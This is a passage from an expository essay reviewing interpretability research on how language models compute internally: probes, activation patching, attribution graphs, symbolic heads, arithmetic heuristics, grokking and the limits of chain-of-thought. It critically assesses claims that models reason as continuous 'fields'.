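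The team removed the six-dimensional space and, as a control, a random space of the same size. Only removing the six-dimensional space made line-break predictions much worse. This control makes the result stronger than most. However, the 95% figure describes averages, and probes trained on individual tokens had a typical error of about five characters.

Other models have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the measurements on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, three directions held 97% of the variation between averages, and the count was easiest to read in layer 5. In every model, the best layer came after the first two, where Anthropic's team had found the curve. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 20% of line breaks correctly, against 64% for a much smaller Pythia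 model, so size doesn't explain which models learn to count. T-Tech suspects the difference comes from the mix of training data, which would mean that a model acquires the curve by training on enough wrapped text.

### Maps that form in the prompt

Training produced the counting curve, but a field that adapts to its input should also form new structure during a conversation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found something like this, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. Then they took a random walk around the grid and gave the model the list of words they visited. The order of the words was the model's only information about the grid.

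At each stage, the team averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages with PCA. As the list grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid. When the words were arranged on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

To measure this without relying on pictures, the team used the Dirichlet energy:

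$$E_G = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. Suppose that "car" lies between "apple" and "bird" on the grid, and that each vector is a single number. If "apple" is 0, "car" is 1 and "bird" is 2, the energy is 4, since the sum counts each link twice. If "car" and "bird" swap vectors, the energy rises to 10. In the experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word. The energy is also zero if all words have the same vector, but the team checked that this had not happened.

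Park and colleagues suggest that the model runs an implicit energy minimisation process, which would be close to a field theory with the length of the text as time. The falling energy is weaker evidence for such a process than it may seem, because any method that gets the map right would lower the energy.

A much simpler mechanism might also produce the map. Suppose attention adds a small share of the previous word's vector to each word's vector. After many visits, the average vector for "apple" would contain a little of each neighbour's vector, and theirs would contain a little of the one for "apple". That alone would move neighbours' averages closer together and make the grid appear in a plot. The team compared the model's accuracy with that of a system that only remembers whether it has seen a word once or twice, and neither version fitted. But those comparisons concern the model's answers,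 so they don't rule out neighbour mixing, which could produce the map without producing the answers.

Another test used the days of the week, which Llama already represents as a ring in their usual order. The team put them on a new ring in a scrambled order. The first two PCA directions still showed the usual order, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough text, the model followed the new order well. Its activations had adapted to the prompt while keeping a pattern from training, which is hard to describe as either pure retrieval or pure adaptation.

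A model can form such a map and still struggle to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found similar maps in three Gemma 3 models and in OLMo 2. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was part of their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although the map was at least as good in that case.

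The team then added examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down the grid", and asked the models to apply it to another word. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy was around 40%. For single-step rules, guessing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would give about 33%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed the words with their coordinates, so most of the difficulty lay in using the map, not in learning the rule. Lepori and colleagues call representations of this kind largely "inert", meaning that researchers can read them from the activations but the model doesn't use them for the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out reasoning, did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. Newer models may well have improved, but the finding still matters for field claims because a striking shape in the activations may contribute little to the answer.

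### How probes and plots mislead

Researchers often look for such structure with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. A probe with thousands of parameters can succeed by memorizing the labels. With 4,096 coordinates and 500 examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its accuracy therefore has to be measured on examples it was not trained on.

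Even this may not be enough if the same words recur in the test. A control task addresses this problem by giving every word an arbitrary label, the same each time the word occurs, and training an identical probe to predict it. If the probe gets 92% right for nouns and verbs but also 90% for the arbitrary labels, the first score is little evidence about grammar in the model. A control score of 55% would make the 92% much more informative.

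A successful probe also doesn't show what shape a representation has. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count from the activations with a straight-line formula that explained 98.5% of the variation, even though the representations of the counts lie on a twisting curve. Similarly, height alone is enough to tell which step of a spiral staircase someone is standing on, even though the staircase curves.

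Two-dimensional plots of activations can mislead because they drop all but two of several thousand dimensions. Points that are far apart in the dropped dimensions can appear close together, just as people on different floors of a spiral staircase seem to stand in the same place when seen from directly above. Anyone who had plotted only the first two directions for the scrambled week would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the prompt.

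Projection can create shapes as well as hide them. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its neighbours and repelled all others. The points settled into a rippled curve much like the one in Claude, although the simulation involved no language. The ripples are a general result of packing many ordered points into few dimensions, so the informative findings about Claude are the ordering of the points and the effect on line breaks.

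Paths are especially easy to misread. If a point takes many random steps in a very high-dimensional space, PCA puts about 61% of the variation in the first direction and 15% in the second, and a plot of the two shows a smooth arc. The residual stream is also a running sum, so a smooth path through it needs to be compared with random steps of the same sizes. A similar effect may explain part of T-Tech's finding that the counting curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, which T-Tech notes matches the line length of 150. A smooth series often yields waves as long as the series itself. Repeating the measurement with lines of 80 characters would help separate the model's contribution from the method's.

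The most general check is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. This network has learned nothing, but it still gives different words different vectors and mixes information between positions. Probes can often identify the input words from its activations, and plots can show clusters. A result that appears equally clearly in the untrained network cannot be evidence of learned reasoning.

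### Paths and phases through the layers

Some researchers treat reasoning as a path that the residual stream follows from layer to layer. Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, propose that in sufficiently large models this path changes character about 42% of the way through the network. Before that point, the activations are in a "liquid" state, and afterwards in a "solid" one with stable basins, which would be attractors in the strict sense. Their main measure is "object integrity":

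$$\Omega(h) = 1 - \frac{\lVert h\rVert_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\lVert h\rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's $d$ coordinates, and $\lVert h\rVert_2$ is the vector's ordinary length. $\Omega$ is 0 if all coordinates are equally large and close to 1 if only one is nonzero. In a 30-billion-parameter model, $\Omega$ jumped from about 0.69 to 0.90 near layer 20. In an 11-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.63 to 0.81. Small models stayed below 0.75, the paper's practical threshold.

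The formula measures less than its name implies. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates, all equal to 1 except for one equal to 300, that one coordinate raises $\Omega$ to about 0.78, which is above the threshold. Large transformers often have a few coordinates with enormous values, and these could produce the jump without any objects or basins. Recomputing $\Omega$ without the largest coordinates would be a simple way to check this.

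The study covers five models from different families, so the effects of size can't be separated from those of design and training. The methods section doesn't give a value for $B$, the number of activations per layer. The results include no untrained network and no comparison between prompts that need reasoning and prompts that don't. The theorems are sound if differences between states shrink from layer to layer in most directions, but a theory of attractors has to show that this happens in a trained model, and the theorems assume it.

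### Notes on colour, fields and operators

Several self-published notes make the field claim more directly. *Spontaneous Chromatic Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2026), which describes itself as a synthesis of empirical findings, argues that language models learn continuous colour spaces and interpolate between colours without being told to, for example by producing orange between red and yellow. It concludes that colour is a "post-symbolic" medium for reasoning.

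The claim about representation is plausible. Gurnee and colleagues reproduce a plot from other researchers in which colours lie along a curve in order of hue. The claim about reasoning needs much more evidence. Plenty of training text states that red and yellow make orange, so a model could give that answer from a stored sentence. The existence of a point between the vectors for red and yellow is also unremarkable, since any two vectors have a midpoint, including those for "red" and "Tuesday". The abstract gives no model names, sample sizes or error rates. A good test would use pairs of colours whose mixtures people rarely describe, and compare the model's answers with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences. It would also need a baseline built only from data on which colour words occur together in text.

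In a note on "field-based reasoning", Eissens, of Ambient Systems in the Netherlands, proposes three experiments that need no retraining. They combine "continuous framing" in the prompt with low-entropy decoding, which makes the choice of the next token less random. In the abstract, Eissens reports stable behaviours that degrade when the model has to explain itself in symbols, and sensibly draws no conclusion about consciousness. However, less random decoding makes almost any output more stable. At a temperature near zero, a model that recites train times will also repeat itself from run to run. The test therefore needs to compare continuous framing with a plain prompt under identical decoding. Asking for an explanation also changes the task, so a different answer doesn't show that a non-symbolic state has collapsed.

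Another note by Eissens comes closer to a controlled experiment. It tests whether a small set of non-symbolic "canon operators" in the prompt can regulate the field. Using open-weight models, it compares ordinary prompts, prompts with the operators, and prompts with the operators removed. According to the abstract, the operators improved continuity, resistance to "symbolic collapse" and the directional consistency of hidden states, and removing them reduced or eliminated the advantage. Measuring hidden states and including an ablation are improvements over relying on a transcript.

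The ablation shows only that the result depends on the operators being in the prompt. The abstract also rules out stylistic and semantic effects, but testing for those would require a fourth condition, with other unusual symbols of the same number and length in the same places. If those symbols worked equally well, the particular operators would have no special role.

Directional consistency needs a baseline too. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but only because they share a large first coordinate. Without it, they are perpendicular. Activations in language models often share a large component like this, and repeating a few symbols in a prompt would make successive states more alike whatever the symbols were. The abstract gives no figures for the size of the advantage or the number of runs. Comparing these symbols with a matched set of dummy operators,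 after subtracting the shared component, could show whether they do anything that other symbols don't.

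## Intervening on the steps inside a model

Gurnee and colleagues could conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its counting curve because the model got line breaks wrong when they removed the curve. A plot alone could not have established that. To establish any claim about what happens between a question and its answer, whether it involves a chain of results or a field, researchers likewise have to change an internal state and check whether the answer changes as the claim predicts.

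### Copying activations from one run to another

The most common way to do this is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Take the question about dreps again. In the "clean" run, the text states that all dreps are green and that Milo is a drep, and the model has to name Milo's colour. In the "corrupted" run, the text is the same except that all dreps are purple. We also need an answer score that measures how strongly the model prefers the clean answer, such as the logit of "green" minus the logit of "purple". The procedure is then:

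1. Run the model on the clean text, and save the activations and the answer score.
2. Run it on the corrupted text and note the answer score.
3. Run it on the corrupted text again, but replace the activation at one chosen place, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved one from the clean run.
4. Let the rest of the network compute as usual and note the new score.

The result is usually expressed as the share of the lost score that the patch restores:

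$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, suppose the answer score is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The recovery is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4, or 75%. Although the text still describes dreps as purple, one activation copied from the clean run has moved the score most of the way back toward "green".

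A 75% recovery doesn't measure the patched head's share of the computation. If one head carries "green" to the word "dreps" and a later head carries it on to the end of the text, patching either head might restore nearly the whole score, and the two recoveries would add up to almost 200%. A 100% recovery can also be trivial, since copying the last position's whole vector after the last layer always restores the answer.

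The choice of corrupted text also affects which parts of the model patching can find. The two texts above differ only in the colour, so patching can find the parts that carry the colour. Any part that works out that Milo is a drep does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. To find that part, we would have to corrupt the sentence about Milo instead.

Ablation removes a component to test whether the model still gives the same answer without it. The simplest way is to set the component's activation to zero, but that can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Researchers therefore often replace the activation with its average over many prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may do the same job.

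### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

A large model has too many components to patch in every combination, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs, the technique used to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. They trained a "replacement model" that approximates Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million features. For a single prompt, an attribution graph shows which active features influenced which others and, eventually, the output. The team removed weak connections and manually grouped features with related meanings.

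They gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, and the graph contained a similar route. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, features for the word "capital" promoted features for naming a capital, and the Texas and capital-naming features together promoted "Austin". They also found signs of a shortcut that reached "Austin" without going through Texas.

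The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The team tested it by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely the same, and Claude answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave completions that weren't capitals.

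The best test was to swap the middle step. The team identified the features for California by using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. The team made similar swaps with other places. They had to activate the features more strongly for some places that were not US states, which suggests that those places fitted the mechanism less naturally.

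This is a silent logic chain, because the answer depended on an internal state that stood for Texas. The researchers could change parts of the model's state separately, and Claude combined the new parts sensibly. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features hardly changed. Someone who believes in attractors could describe the swap as a push from one basin into another, but if the model had settled into one undivided state for "the capital of Texas", interfering with part of it should have disturbed the rest.

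Claude can also prepare an intermediate result well before it uses that result. The team gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the team did it at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The method may have missed them in the others, or Claude may not always plan.

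### Variables and the words that fill them

The Dallas chain involves facts Claude learned in training. A stronger test of reasoning without stored content uses material with no useful associations. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of randomly chosen tokens that followed one of two rules. In an ABA sequence, the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. After two complete examples, the model had to finish a third with new tokens, which Llama-3.1 70B did correctly 95% of the time.

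The team proposed that the model does this in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head:

| Kind of head | Where in the network | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction head | Early layers | Compares the tokens in an example and represents each by its role, such as A or B |
| Symbolic induction head | Middle layers | Predicts which role comes next, from the pattern of roles in the examples |
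| Retrieval head | Later layers | Finds the token that fills this role in the current sequence and promotes it |

To test this, they needed a patch that would have one effect if it carried a role and another if it carried a word. With ordinary words in place of their random tokens, one prompt might be "cup moss cup, lamp tide lamp, rope fig", which follows ABA and continues with "rope". Another could be "moss cup cup, tide lamp lamp, fig rope", which follows ABB and also continues with "rope". Suppose we copy an activation from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If it carries the word "rope", the answer stays the same. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the answer becomes "fig", the second item in the last group of the ABA prompt.

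The patches moved the models' preferences toward "fig" in early layers at the last item of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. These locations match the first two kinds of head. For the retrieval heads, the team used two prompts with the same rule but with the last two tokens swapped, so that only the literal answer differed. With these prompts, the effect appeared in later layers. The team measured all of these effects as the change in the difference between two logits, which is the numerator of the recovery formula.

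Removing the heads confirmed that the model needed them. Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, and the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero as the team removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads to get as large an effect. Yang and colleagues call the heads both sufficient and necessary for the task. "Sufficient" here means that patching the heads changes the answer while the rest of the model works normally, not that the heads could solve the task alone.

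The heads in the middle layers also seem to do something other than simple copying. Many transformers have ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to be predicted next. A head's score as an ordinary induction head barely correlated with its score as a symbolic induction head (0.11).

The team tested 13 models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had the three kinds of head and solved the task almost perfectly when given ten examples. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in letter-string and word analogies, but word analogies often relied on different heads. So the models may use the same general strategy across tasks without having one general reasoning module.

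These results make it harder to say whether the model uses templates. ABA is a pattern with slots, but the model can infer which pattern applies from the examples in its prompt and fill the slots with new combinations of tokens. Someone could reasonably say that it adapted to the input and did not retrieve an answer. But it did reuse a stored mechanism for representing roles and matching them with tokens, which is a template in the broadest sense.

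The roles are also not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still carried some information about the particular tokens. However, a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the representation did generalise. Yang and colleagues say their findings partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the networks seem to have developed a form of symbol processing. The findings fit Smolensky's position at least as well, because he thought that rule-based descriptions would be useful but approximate.

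### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Models may do arithmetic without an orderly internal chain of steps, although the task looks ideal for one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models: two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used only short prompts that the models answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =", and covered all four basic operations.

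They first looked for the circuit, the set of connected components that does the calculation. For each prompt, they replaced one component's output with the output it gave for an unrelated sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two sums' answers shifted. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then made the answer more likely at that position.

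To check that they had found most of the mechanism, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation and calculated the circuit's "faithfulness":

$$F = \frac{s_{\text{circuit only}} - s_{\text{all ablated}}}{s_{\text{full model}} - s_{\text{all ablated}}}$$

This formula has the same form as the recovery formula. The score $s$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations, so it preserved nearly all of this score. In the later feed-forward layers, good performance required only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

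Most of these neurons behaved like crude rules of thumb, which the team calls heuristics. One activated strongly for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number or to a result with a particular remainder. This fits well with the view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories, with a numerical pattern as the key and a set of plausible answers as the value. Together, such neurons can pick out an answer that none of them picks out alone. For 226 − 68, if one neuron promotes every number from 150 to 165 and another promotes every number that ends in 8, only 158 is promoted by both.

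The team sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and then removed them one type at a time. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 points on prompts where the removed type should apply, more than on prompts where it should not. The drop was only partial because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Removing neurons chosen from several types to match each prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of unrelated neurons.

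Errors were also consistent with this account. Incorrect answers had more associated neurons on average than correct ones, although the team had expected that a model might fail when too few heuristics applied. But the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker when the model got it wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. Of the results here, this comes closest to reasoning without a logic chain, because many weak influences act in parallel and their sum determines the answer. But some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and produce information for later layers, so the models still use intermediate results. The heuristics are also stored and reused, so the finding is poor evidence for reasoning without templates and instead suggests that the models have many small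 ones.

The team defined the types of heuristic by looking at the activations, and counted a neuron as a match if more than 60% of the prompts overlapped. They may therefore have found only the patterns they knew how to recognise. The models also read multi-digit numbers as single tokens, so they could not easily use the digit-by-digit methods taught in school. A model that reads each digit separately might do arithmetic differently.

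Kantamneni and Tegmark's helices are partly compatible with these findings. A neuron that is active for every number ending in 8 follows a wave with a period of ten, which a rotation can produce. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use wave-like features for addition, but argue that these are only part of the mechanism.

### Exact addition with waves

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines a continuous mechanism in a much smaller network, a single-layer transformer trained to add whole numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 past a full turn.

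The network learned to treat numbers as angles. Its embedding table turns each number $a$ into the values $\sin(w_k a)$ and $\cos(w_k a)$ for a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Each frequency is like a separate clock hand, and $k$ is the number of full turns it makes as $a$ goes from 0 to 113. The attention and feed-forward parts then combine the two numbers with standard trigonometric identities. If $x$ is the angle for $a$ and $y$ the angle for $b$, one of these is

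$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Finally, the output matrix compares this combined angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$. The logit of each answer is approximately

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed strengths. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every wave peaks at the correct answer.

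A single wave would separate the correct answer from some wrong ones by too narrow a margin. The network used five waves, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. In the earlier example of 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7. At the wrong answer 15, the wave for $k = 14$ is at 0.998, almost as high as at 7, but the wave for $k = 35$ is at −0.99. If all five waves counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 15 only about 1.4.

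The researchers confirmed the mechanism in several ways. The formula above explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with the formula's values reduced the error on new sums. Removing the five frequencies lowered the network's performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it.

This network uses overlapping waves to carry out an exact rule of arithmetic. It applies the rule to nearly all pairs of numbers, including the 70% that it never saw in training. It also computes intermediate results, going from each number's angle to the angle of the sum. Yet everything between its input and output is continuous, and someone who saw only a plot of the waves might well call its state a field.

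During training, the network first memorised the answers to its training sums and failed on new ones. Nanda and colleagues found that the wave mechanism then grew gradually, while performance on new sums was still poor. Performance improved suddenly later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. So for part of its training, the network contained both stored answers and a general procedure. Du and colleagues saw the opposite order in their addition models, which learned to add before they memorised the false answers.

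We can't assume that a large language model is this tidy, because Nanda and colleagues trained their network only on a task with a neat mathematical structure. The waves do appear in more than one network design, though. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) investigates how they arise in a two-layer network without attention.

### Intermediate results that a model could put into words

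The middle step in the Dallas example has an obvious name, but a wave or a neuron for results between 150 and 180 does not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, introduces the "Jacobian lens", a more recent method for finding states that a model could name. It improves on the logit lens, which often gives unreadable results in earlier layers.

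The Jacobian lens takes account of how the later layers usually transform the state. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \operatorname{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The fraction describes how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an intermediate state $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ estimates its usual effect on the final state, and the model's output matrix $W_U$ converts that estimate into scores for words. Averaging picks out states that generally make a word more likely, now or later, rather than states that do so only in a single context.

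In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five. As it counted, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, though neither was in the prompt or the reply. The model seems to have tracked its progress without writing it down.

The paper calls the states that combine a small number of these word directions the "J-space". To test whether the model uses them, the researchers can measure how strongly a state points in the directions of two words, then swap the two values and leave the rest of the state unchanged. This is a more precise version of replacing Texas with California, because it needs no separately trained replacement model. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

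If this is right, models use both chains of nameable results and looser processing. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), compares the two to deliberately planning where to shop and automatically adjusting one's posture. This gives some support to the claim that most of a model's processing doesn't take the form of verbal steps. But the reasoning that suffered most without the J-space is the kind that field claims are usually about. Most of the model's features also lie outside the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with a field that involves the whole state equally.

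The lens looks only for directions linked to tokens in the vocabulary, so it may miss intermediate results that no single token names, such as the five waves in the modular addition network. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, the same state can be written as many different mixtures of word directions. The researchers therefore allow only a few words at a time, and they acknowledge that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

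The basic technique does not require access to Claude. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It also notes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### When several explanations fit

These studies explain only a small part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even those graphs capture only a fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model leaves errors, which the graphs include as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes Claude's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why attention moved it there.

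The Dallas experiment still stands even though the graphs fail on three quarters of prompts, because the team changed Claude itself and got the answer that the proposed middle step predicted. Neither result shows that Claude usually reasons in clear steps or that the other prompts involve a field. A graph could equally fail because of a missing feature, an important attention pattern, or a mechanism that nobody has thought of. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add them to the graphs, which closes part of the gap.

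A deeper problem is that one behaviour can have several explanations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. A circuit found in one model may therefore be absent from another that gives the same answers. More worryingly, researchers may be able to match several algorithms to a single network.

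*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how serious this problem can be. To claim that a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by copying the part of the state that supposedly holds a variable from one run into another. The test counts as a success if the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Most studies allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activation space but not bend it.

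Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the task. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output is reachable from each layer, and that the network is large enough for its layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Because each input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and assign whatever value the algorithm requires, so researchers end up attributing to the network reasoning that happens in the map.

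This also happened in practice. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then chooses one. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted Pythia models that had random weights and had learned nothing. It could also fit small trained models that could not do the task. With linear maps, the fit was close to perfect only in the fully trained model that could do the task.

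So a good fit means little unless researchers restrict the map. They usually allow only linear maps, but some information in models may not be linear, and Sutter and colleagues have no principled rule for how much complexity to allow. They also found that linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the network performed the task, which suggests that even a linear map can perform part of the computation itself.

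The same problem affects field theories. If researchers can choose any map from activations to a "field" after seeing the results, they can make nearly any run look like a state settling into place. A field theorist therefore has to specify the map in advance, along with an intervention whose result could contradict the theory.

Testing on new content is a good additional check. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Yang and colleagues' decoder passed a similar test with new tokens. In the Dallas study, the team named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results.

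## Removing the written reasoning

Stopping a model from writing out its reasoning is a cruder intervention than swapping Texas for California in its activations, but it doesn't require access to them. If the answers get worse, the written logic chain helped. If they stay the same, the model didn't need the text, though it may still have computed intermediate results without writing them down.

Removing the written reasoning hardly changes the answers on many tasks. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combines results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out the reasoning helped a great deal with mathematics and logic but much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, models were almost as accurate without it unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Users who doubt that a chatbot needs written steps to answer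 an ordinary question are therefore often right. Written reasoning helps more with mathematics and logic because they often require many steps that each depend on the one before, and a transformer can perform only a limited number of these while computing a single token.

### Why layers limit the number of steps

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. The order changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBDAE, then CBDEA. The obvious way to find the final order is to update the order after each swap. A 60-layer transformer that did this without writing out the steps, using one layer for each swap, could follow at most 60 swaps.

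A model could work faster by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, because any two consecutive rearrangements of the row amount to a single rearrangement. This takes 6 rounds for 64 swaps and 10 for 1,024, so a model might handle surprisingly long sequences without writing anything. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the sequence, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

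Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a general limit of this kind in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. A network of simple logic gates can compute anything a transformer can compute in a single run, and the number of stages it needs stays constant however long the input is. Most experts believe no such network of reasonable size can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps. If they are right, every transformer that answers without writing out its reasoning will fail on long enough sequences of swaps.

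Written tokens remove this obstacle, as the same two researchers showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each run through the layers has to handle only one swap. For a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible sequence of dependent layers grows from

$$L \quad\text{to}\quad L\,(T+1)$$

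A model with 60 layers that writes 100 tokens before its answer can perform 6,060 layer computations in sequence, instead of 60. The written tokens add sequential steps only if they contain intermediate results. A row of dots lets the model compute at more positions in parallel, but the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so it still has only 60 sequential layers in which to reach a result.

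The limit on silent computation assumes that the activations have limited numerical precision, the number of layers is fixed, and the input can be arbitrarily long. Applying the limit to cups also relies on an unproved conjecture about logic gates, and it doesn't apply to three or four cups, because a constant number of stages can handle them. The theorem doesn't imply that a particular model will fail at ten swaps, or even at a thousand. The result about written tokens shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

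The limit applies to ordinary transformers even if a field theory describes their states as continuous. The theorem covers everything a transformer does in one run, however holistic it may look, as long as its activations have limited precision, as those of real models do.

Researchers have begun to measure how much hidden sequential computation a model can do. One measure is "opaque serial depth", a concept from researchers at Google DeepMind. It is roughly the length of the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a way to calculate it. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate of about 400 operations for one run of GPT-3.

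### How much models can work out silently

A theoretical limit doesn't show how much of the available depth a trained model uses. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) tests this with a benchmark that gives a model an unrelated task and makes the language of the reply depend on a problem. For example, the model should reply in Spanish if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model has to choose the language with its first word, before it can write any reasoning.

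The benchmark has 4,000 items in eight categories, from arithmetic to moral and spatial reasoning. Hagendorff and Fabi tested 18 models, leaving out models that write long chains of thought by default. GPT-4.5 scored highest at 74.7%, followed by Grok-2 at 67.2%, while Llama 4 Scout scored 11.5%. Larger models generally scored higher, but Llama 3.1 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion.

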